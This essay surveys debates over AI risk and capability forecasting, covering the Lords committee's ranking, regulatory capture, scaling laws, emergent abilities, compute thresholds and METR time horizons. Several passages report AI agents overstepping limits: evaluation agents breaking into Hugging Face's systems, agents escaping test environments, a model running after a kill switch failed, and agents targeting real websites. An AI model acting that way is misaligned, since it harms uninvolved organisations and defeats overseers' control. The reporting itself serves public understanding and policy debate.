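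*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of the sceptics, concedes that they are probably closer to right about jobs, since the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035. But it argues that although AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, this does not make it like earlier technologies.

I think a more damaging reply is that AI can harm people who have not adopted it. For example, a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital that refuses to buy it.

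The agents in OpenAI's evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation. Slow adoption of AI elsewhere in the economy did not protect the company.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discussed such cases in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. AI safety researchers had largely treated the break-ins as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. Others blamed poor computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan took a position between the two, which they still call the "normal technology" view.

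The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows a phrase from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents that arise when the parts of a complex, tightly connected system interact in ways nobody planned. Perrow did not mean "normal" as reassurance, because he thought some systems would keep having such accidents however careful their operators were.

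Events in September gave some support to both sides. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that agents had escaped from test environments, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Sceptics can point out that the engineers did stop it and that a faulty switch can be repaired. But ordinary safety practice protects people only where companies carry it out well, and this failure came two months after the attack on Hugging Face. If agents keep escaping from companies that have the standard controls in place, that will be strong evidence that such controls are not enough. Rapid adoption in hospitals or power grids without the usual proof of reliability would count against the other half of the sceptics' thesis.

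### Do future dangers crowd out present ones?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue that talk of powerful future AI draws attention away from the companies that cause harm today. They had already warned about the bias and environmental impact of language models in 2021, when they and two colleagues described the models as "stochastic parrots", which string together likely words without understanding them.

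More than 100 organisations and individuals made a similar complaint to Rishi Sunak in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. They called the summit a missed opportunity because it gave large companies a prominent place and left out many of the workers and communities already affected by AI. Their examples of present harm included workers dismissed by an algorithm and loan applicants who were unfairly profiled.

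Hardly anyone denies that such harms exist. *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI hype statement*, a letter to von der Leyen, also lists discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental harms. People disagree about whether concern about catastrophe leads governments to do less about these harms.

AISI offers some evidence that fear of catastrophe can displace concern about bias. When the institute changed its name in 2025, its website replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to "unequal outcomes", according to a Politico report quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. But Transformer attributed the change mostly to Britain's wish to please the new Trump administration. It also thought separating ethics from safety was sensible, because combining them had led Republicans to reject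 both. On that account, party politics did more than fear of catastrophe to remove bias from the institute's stated concerns.

People with very different aims make the distraction argument. Gebru uses it to call for more control over AI companies, but the witnesses the Lords committee cites for it include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has campaigned against rules for AI models.

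Some measures would help with both present and future harms. If companies had to report incidents and let outsiders examine their systems, investigators could look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities. Some harms that were still in the future in 2023 have also since happened, as AI agents have attacked real organisations. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, still worries less about extinction than about people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others, but this is a reason to study misuse now.

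The claim of crowding out could be checked against government budgets. It would be hard to sustain if governments that spent more on catastrophic risks also gave more money and staff to the bodies that enforce discrimination and privacy law.

### How a Lords committee ranked the risks

The Lords committee came closest to an official middle view. It heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence, and published its report in February 2024. It graded the size of the harm using the bands in the government's National Risk Register, and treated existential risk separately.

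| Kind of risk | Examples | Size of harm | Judgement in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security | Cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images, disinformation | Minor to moderate: up to 200 deaths, or hundreds of millions of pounds | The most immediate risks over the next three years |
| Catastrophic | Release of a biological or chemical agent, destructive cyber tools, failure of critical infrastructure | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds | Not likely within three years, but possible |
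| Existential | People lose control of systems far beyond their understanding | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten |

The committee expected models to make existing crimes easier and cheaper before they made new ones possible. One witness, the head of a firm that fights disinformation, estimated that Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million. He thought a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

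The members thought that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and they called wider concerns about existential risk exaggerated. But they found no agreed warning signs for a catastrophe, and asked the institute to publish some "as an immediate priority". They also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models and called it naïve to rely on promises from a few firms. They thought the danger was low but still wanted urgent research, because they did not trust anyone to notice if that estimate became wrong.

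Their first deadline falls in February 2027. The ranking has held up fairly well, since cyber attacks and fraud remain the clearest harms, but some of the technical evidence soon became outdated. The committee wrote that there did not yet seem to be agents that could move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks, though it did not rule out a sudden advance. Something close to that happened at Hugging Face less than two and a half years later, but it did not cause catastrophic damage.

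The ten-year judgement is less precise than it looks. The committee used both "highly likely" and "remote chance" when writing about existential risk. If it used them as British intelligence analysts do, "highly likely" means a probability of about 80–90%, which leaves a 10–20% chance of disaster, while "remote chance" means at most about 5%. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. He and the committee seem to disagree widely, but their wording alone does not show by how much.

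### Who gains from the alarm?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main deep-learning team, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument that year and drew a parallel with Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol wicked and bootleggers supported because they could profit from selling it illegally. He cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers.

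Safety rules could plausibly favour large, established companies. A company with billions in revenue can afford a large compliance department, but a start-up may not be able to. Licensing also favours companies that keep their weights secret over those that publish them, because nobody can recall published weights. The Lords committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and wanted safeguards against it inside AISI.

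Another version of the argument is that warnings of danger serve as hype. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, whether or not it wants regulation. Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who helped write the June declaration, told AFP that the main laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment in a "competition to the death".

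Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that leading companies could coordinate on safety. In autumn 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and said this could look like "moat digging", Fladgate reports. TRT Haber's *Anthropic yatırımcısı Tallinn* reports that after AISI's letter some critics still said technology leaders made dramatic predictions to promote their products or protect their dominance.

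A company's motive is a good reason to give its statements less weight and look for evidence from elsewhere, though it does not make those statements false. In July, for example, a commentary discussed by Willison (2026) raised the question of whether the Hugging Face attack was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI before it knew who was responsible. That makes a stunt much less likely.

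Critics of AI safety have financial backing too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to want AI unregulated have promoted the story that AI safety is a paid campaign. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also spread warnings. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wants companies to stop training new models, which would hurt his own investments. The companies also disagree with each other. In November Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang criticised Anthropic as too willing to let AI take decisions that belong to people. Amodei called the charge that he favoured surrendering human control "absurd" and described some of his rivals' messages as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Business Standard.

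In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) think that the executives' alarm may be self-serving but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Ng and Andreessen's explanation would be weaker if outside testers kept finding as much danger as the companies described, or if the companies backed rules that cost them a great deal and spared small competitors. It would be stronger if the companies' warnings regularly went beyond what independent tests found.

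### Would safety measures cost growth, or the lead over China?

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the other governments. He warned too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that those who predicted doom had expected one model to improve itself and leave all the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had ended up close together and kept overtaking one another. This was a reasonable observation about competition, but it has less bearing on cyber attacks or biological weapons, because several equally capable models can be just as dangerous as one.

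In May 2025 Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said that people were exaggerating them beyond the evidence, according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By August 2026 he was criticising a proposed body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He said that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win if AI faced similar delays.

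The argument about China counts mainly against slow licensing. Delays of years would be very damaging in a field where new generations arrive about once a year, but the early access under the American order on cyber tests lasts at most 30 days, about a tenth of the gap between Google's last two generations. Testers can also do some of their work while the developer finishes its own checks, and research into better tests or safeguards need not delay a release at all.

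When Sunak founded the British institute, critics similarly feared that it would slow innovation or repeat work that companies already did, according to Eastern Eye. Its tests have since revealed behaviour that the developers had not expected. But this summer the institute halted some tests after models with unrestricted internet access targeted real websites.

The race with China can also be a reason to take AI's dangers seriously. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the United States should keep its lead because the technology is so unusual, and that it must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Anyone who holds that view has a strong reason to want good research on cyber defence.

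Trump's own position is less clear. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", but his administration's actions suggest that it takes some of them seriously. Later that month OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns, and Trump called the heads of the laboratories to the White House. His administration also stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which Tallinn praised as a step in the right direction, TRT Haber reports.

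The argument about growth will look weak if countries that test models before release grow as fast as those that do not. The argument about China will also look weak if Chinese developers accept similar tests, or if a single AI-related attack costs more than the delays would have.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The best-known changes of position in 2026 came from people who had never been sceptics. In September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for slower development. All three had spoken of serious dangers before, but they now supported a different policy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the call, arguing that companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

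The Hugging Face attack did not change Kaplan's mind. He told Mounk that existential risk from AI was "a made-up risk" that people had absorbed from films, unlike biological warfare or nuclear war. His comparison with aliens understates the case for concern in one respect, because AI agents have broken into several organisations' systems, while nobody has met an alien. But a break-in is far from extinction, and the incidents do not show how an AI system would get from one to the other. The psychologist Steven Pinker also still argued that AI might not be so dangerous, and Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

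Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a different line, arguing against numerical estimates of doom. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of catastrophe, and they distrust these estimates for similar reasons. They see little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. But they add that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage", and they want developers and governments to deal with the risks. They consider what an agent can break into a more urgent question than what it wants.

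Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the incidents are early signs of a growing problem or faults that companies will learn to prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites. That total cannot settle the question by itself, because companies that run more agents can see more incidents even if each agent behaves better. The number of serious incidents per hour of agents' work, measured the same way for each generation of models, would be more useful. If that rate fell as models became more capable, it would support Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary safety practice, but if it rose despite tighter controls, it would support the officials' case.

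## Can anyone tell in advance what the next model will be able to do?

Hogarth's warning of October 2023 was a forecast about models that nobody had finished training. Developers can forecast quite well how accurately such a model will predict text, but it is much harder to forecast what people will be able to do with it. Since 2023 even specialists have got this badly wrong, sometimes expecting too little and sometimes too much.

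### What scaling laws predict

In pre-training, a model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are, so lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and developers average this over a large amount of text.

A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the training run. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with over 16 billion, and fitted this formula to the results:

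L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, most of which are weights.
- D is the number of tokens the model reads in training.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and B set the size of the penalties for having a small model and for having little training text. The exponents α and β set how fast those penalties shrink as N and D grow.

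The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so the formula also shows how best to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, explains that developers should increase both at about the same rate. Most large models of the time were trained on far too little text for their size. GPT-3 was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), whereas the formula favoured about 20.

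Hoffmann's team then used this principle to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers, the two penalties are about 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss is about 1.94. If a developer has ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly between N and D, each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties shrink to about 0.06 and 0.12, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.86. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%.

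Nobody can tell from those figures whether the larger model could break into a computer network. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which is about breaking into networks. The same small improvement in loss could come from spelling surnames better or from a better grasp of how software fails.

Even forecasts of the loss become less accurate the further they extrapolate. The formula describes Hoffmann's own data well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs, used it to predict larger ones, and found that the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Forecasting the next generation of models also requires predicting larger runs from smaller ones.

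According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how its base models had improved at predicting text. It suggested that other companies do the same so that everyone could judge the pace of progress. OpenAI measured the improvement by perplexity, which is e^L. In the example above, perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.5, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens instead of 6.9. Unlike an exam score, perplexity has no ceiling of 100%. But OpenAI's figures cover only base models, so they leave out any improvement a company adds through reinforcement learning, tools or longer reasoning.

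### Do new abilities appear without warning?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On tasks that require such an ability, smaller models do no better than guessing, until a larger one suddenly does well. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, a government could test every existing model for a dangerous ability and find nothing, and the next model could still have it.

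In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. They blamed "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025), such as giving 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else. When they plotted the same models' results on continuous measures, most of the curves were smooth.

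Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one uncorrected mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right raised to the tenth power. This is LeCun's formula for long answers, and it also shows how quickly results improve once errors become rare. In the table, the error rate per step halves with each row.

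| Success at each step | Success at a ten-step task | Success at a hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 98.75% | 88% | 28% |

Between 80% and 90% per step, the model only became more reliable at what it could already do, but someone who sees only the ten-step scores might think it had learned something new. An extra percentage point per step also raises the ten-step score more when the model is already reliable. Going from 80% to 81% adds 1.4 points, and going from 95% to 96% adds 6.6.

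But the choice of metric does not seem to explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two sets of exam questions. They counted right answers and also used a continuous measure, the probability each model gave to the right answer. Even on the continuous measure, scores improved only after the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level.

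*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including the length and variety of the words the models produce. Those models were small, so the result is only weak evidence about a frontier model's ability to do something dangerous. The paper notes that Schaeffer and his co-authors had accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

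The dispute matters less than it seems for anyone who wants a warning. Schaeffer's explanation makes a jump predictable only if somebody has listed the steps of the task and measured how well smaller models do each one. Researchers can do that for arithmetic but not for a harmful task that nobody has thought of. Du's tipping points have a similar drawback, because researchers learn where one lies only after a model has passed it.

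### Why a smooth curve can still surprise a government

An all-or-nothing score often describes harm accurately, even though it may poorly describe what a model has learned. A burglar who must pick ten locks to reach a vault fails if he picks only nine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows more generally that a hidden score can rise gradually with a model's size while the observed result flips from failure to success at a threshold. Officials mostly care about what a model can do once it passes that threshold.

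Testers get particularly little warning before models become able to do long tasks. Suppose they run the hundred-step task 100 times on a model that succeeds at 95% of steps. The model completes the whole task only 0.6% of the time, so there is a 55% chance that every run fails, and the testers may well report that the model cannot do the task. If each new generation halves the error rate per step, the success rate on the whole task rises to 8% in the next generation and 28% in the one after. Testers would get an earlier warning by measuring success on the separate steps, or by helping the model with some of them and recording how much help it needs.

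Something similar happened in mathematics in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 150.0, and its Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 162.5, a gain of about a year's normal progress or slightly less.

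Yet on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% and Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch finds that scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve as the index rises. A large gain in general ability barely changes the score near the bottom or top of the curve, but a small gain changes it a lot in the steep middle. People who followed only the FrontierMath scores would therefore have seen little progress before the jump.

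Late in 2026, three American bodies responsible for cyber security, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to new kinds of encryption. He takes this as a sign that AI will gain abilities nobody thought to list in advance. The details were still unclear when he wrote, so it is too early to count this as a confirmed case of an unforeseen ability.

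### Why laws count computing power

Legislators wanted to identify the riskiest models before anyone had tested them, and training compute gave them a way to do it. A developer can calculate it before training starts, either from the size of the model and the amount of training text or from the number of chips and how long they will run. Large amounts of compute are also expensive and hard to hide. Scaling laws gave some reason to think that models trained with more compute would be more capable.

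President Biden's executive order, which President Trump later revoked, therefore required developers to report on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the limit was 10^23. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla's training took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, so the European limit is about 17 times that figure and the general American limit was about 170 times.

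A fixed compute limit covers fewer capable models as methods improve. The UK government's discussion paper cited a rate of algorithmic improvement that halves the compute needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 would need about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, an eighth of the European limit. A developer who used the full 10^25 on a mediocre design would still have to comply.

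Reasoning models weakened the link further. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, which did not reason at length before answering. Epoch AI scores it at 137.6, five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek offer an even clearer comparison because they share a base model. V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1. R1, which had additional reinforcement learning, came out less than a month later and scores 139.7.

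A law can count the operations used in reinforcement learning as part of training, but they may add a lot of ability even if they are a small share of the total. Users can also add computing later by letting a model reason for longer, and a law cannot count that in advance. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning.

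Compute still helps regulators decide which companies should have to test their models, since no tiny company can train a frontier model from scratch, but it is a poor guide to which of those models are dangerous. The EU partly allows for this. The European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the compute limit, and the developer of a model above the limit can argue that those rules should not apply.

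### How earlier forecasts turned out

Hogarth did not say how large a "significant jump" would be, so readers have to pick a measure afterwards. In one edition of Epoch AI's index, the highest score rose about four points in 15 months, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It then rose nearly six points in three months, reaching 135.9 in September 2024 with o1-preview, an early version of o1. Scores differ slightly between editions because Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or tests; another edition has GPT-4 at 126.2 and o1-preview at 135.8.

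By this measure, the jump that the Taskforce expected did happen. OpenAI released o1-preview a few months after the period in which Hogarth expected companies to finish training, but his forecast may still have been right, because companies often test a finished model for months before releasing it. The jump came from teaching a model to reason before it answered, whereas someone relying on scaling laws in 2023 would have expected it to come from a much larger base model. Since then, the record for reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with only 6 for other models.

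So the Taskforce was roughly right about the size and timing of the change without knowing its cause. That is fairly good for a warning to ministers. The warning would have been less useful to a researcher choosing which safeguards to work on, because long written reasoning created new ways to monitor a model and new ways for a model to mislead people.

Some people made the opposite error in August 2025, when they were disappointed by GPT-5 and concluded that progress was stalling. On the index, GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but almost 24 points above GPT-4. Users had already received most of that improvement in smaller steps, through models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

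After GPT-5, the record kept rising by about 15 points a year, close to the earlier trend. It passed 155 in December 2025 and reached 162.5 with Fable 5 in June 2026. The lead also changed hands quickly. GPT-4 had held first place for about a year, but the longest lead since, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

Panels of forecasters did worse than the trend line. In a tournament that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. Both groups had also given low odds to the scores that models later reached on three other tests, so the miss is less likely to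 be bad luck alone.

A more recent forecast proved too low within months. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. Their median prediction was that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the top score on the tests, but even the low end of the plausible range, which runs from eight minutes to an hour, is above the seven minutes predicted for 2028.

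People close to the work have been surprised too. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, found in November 2026 that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about two. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

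### METR's time horizons

The most influential forecasts of what models will do next rely on a chart that METR first published in March 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the test behind the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

The chart shows each model's 50% time horizon, a measure described in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the models. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself may need only ten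 minutes.

The horizon is easier to understand than an index score because it is a length of time, and it has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original tasks with a larger set and revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over two years, that revision increases the projected growth in the horizon from about 21-fold to about 48-fold. The new tasks also raised the horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although the models had not changed.

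In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much the results depend on its estimates of how long each task takes a person. METR had treated these estimates as exact, even for tasks that only a few people had tried or that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If the estimates were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

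At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months, so this alone could make a forecast of when models will reach a given task length wrong by that much. The trend is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of which tasks they can do today.

Some doublings of a model's time horizon also take much more improvement than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, took much more improvement. This may explain some of the rapid growth in the early part of the chart.

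Most of the tasks are now too easy to measure what the best models can do. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

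A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Forecasts based on coding tasks may therefore overestimate how well models will do at work such as choosing a research direction, but they may be quite accurate for harmful tasks with an obvious test of success.

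METR also has limited capacity. It warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may not measure a new model until some time after release, or may skip it. Because records rarely last three months, the chart can be out of date when an official looks at it.

### The latest scores, and what the models do at work

GPT-6 Astra set a record of 166 on Epoch's index in September 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on the mathematical tests but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone worried about cyber attacks might therefore have wanted to examine Fable first, even though Astra had the higher overall score.

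In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174, according to the website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. That score can't be compared directly with the earlier 166, because Epoch has since refitted the index, and GPT-4 is now at 122. The distance from GPT-5 is a better guide, because Epoch uses that model to fix the scale. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5 after about 15 months, a rate of about 19 points a year, compared with the earlier 14. One strong release can produce such a figure, so it will take another two or three record-setting models to show whether progress has sped up.

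A model can score this high and still not be a competent employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two that lead its index.

Ramez Naam makes a broader version of this complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks inside AI companies only when the tasks would take a person no more than about 9 minutes (at Google) or 16 minutes (at OpenAI). Extrapolations from Epoch's index to METR's scale give figures 41 and 33 times as long. He estimates that the figure in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, is more than 100 times too high.

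Naam has found a real gap, though his comparison probably makes it look too large. METR's times come from generally skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the company's code may finish up to ten times faster. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also makes horizons much shorter. Naam's figure for OpenAI includes his own adjustments, which favoured the models.

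OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The models are improving quickly, though they remain well behind the most dramatic extrapolations. The variation between kinds of work may be a bigger problem for forecasters. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, and no one could have predicted from the loss or an index score which kind they would do better.

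## Why start the research before the model exists?

Safeguards take time to develop. If researchers start only once the model exists, people may already be using it, inside the company that made it or outside, before the safeguards are ready. The drawback of starting early is that nobody can reliably predict what the next model will do, so researchers can't be sure what they will be dealing with.

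### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio and colleagues updated in 2026, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments often have to make decisions about coming AI models before much scientific evidence exists. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and after a sudden leap in capabilities it may be too late to reduce the risk.

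Some of the evidence is slow to appear because the science is hard, and waiting may help with that. Bengio and colleagues note that engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability, which nobody can yet do for an AI model. Other evidence exists only inside the companies, and waiting does not make them share it. Outsiders can rarely reproduce it because training a leading model is too expensive. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

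A major law also usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Legal scholars call this mismatch the "pacing problem", according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026).

The dilemma is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. By then, people depend on the technology. For example, by the time city governments understood what traffic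 does to air and streets, people had built homes, shops and jobs around driving.

In Collingridge's account, control weakens because people come to depend on a technology, which usually takes years. But an AI model can do damage before anyone depends on it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face during a test. There can therefore be much less time to learn than there was with cars.

Collingridge favoured arrangements that governments can adjust as evidence comes in, and he did not think his dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018) found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers cite him far more than they engage with him. That may be why people often quote the dilemma as if it were hopeless.

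Research fits that advice better than most rules do. If a government pays for a study of a danger that never appears, it loses the money, but no company has redesigned a product and Parliament has no law to repeal. So someone can think it is too early to regulate and still want the research to begin, as Sunak did in 2023. But Collingridge asked for both knowledge and the ability to act on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, lists technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as the requirements for acting. AISI has the technical skill and some of the administrative capacity, but it cannot block a release.

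### Can companies wait and still be ready?

Several AI companies have tried to ease the dilemma with "if-then commitments". A company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, so nobody has to agree on when, or whether, the ability will arrive. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security, restrict who can use the model and monitor its use.

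The companies have already acted on some of these promises. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed such a threshold.

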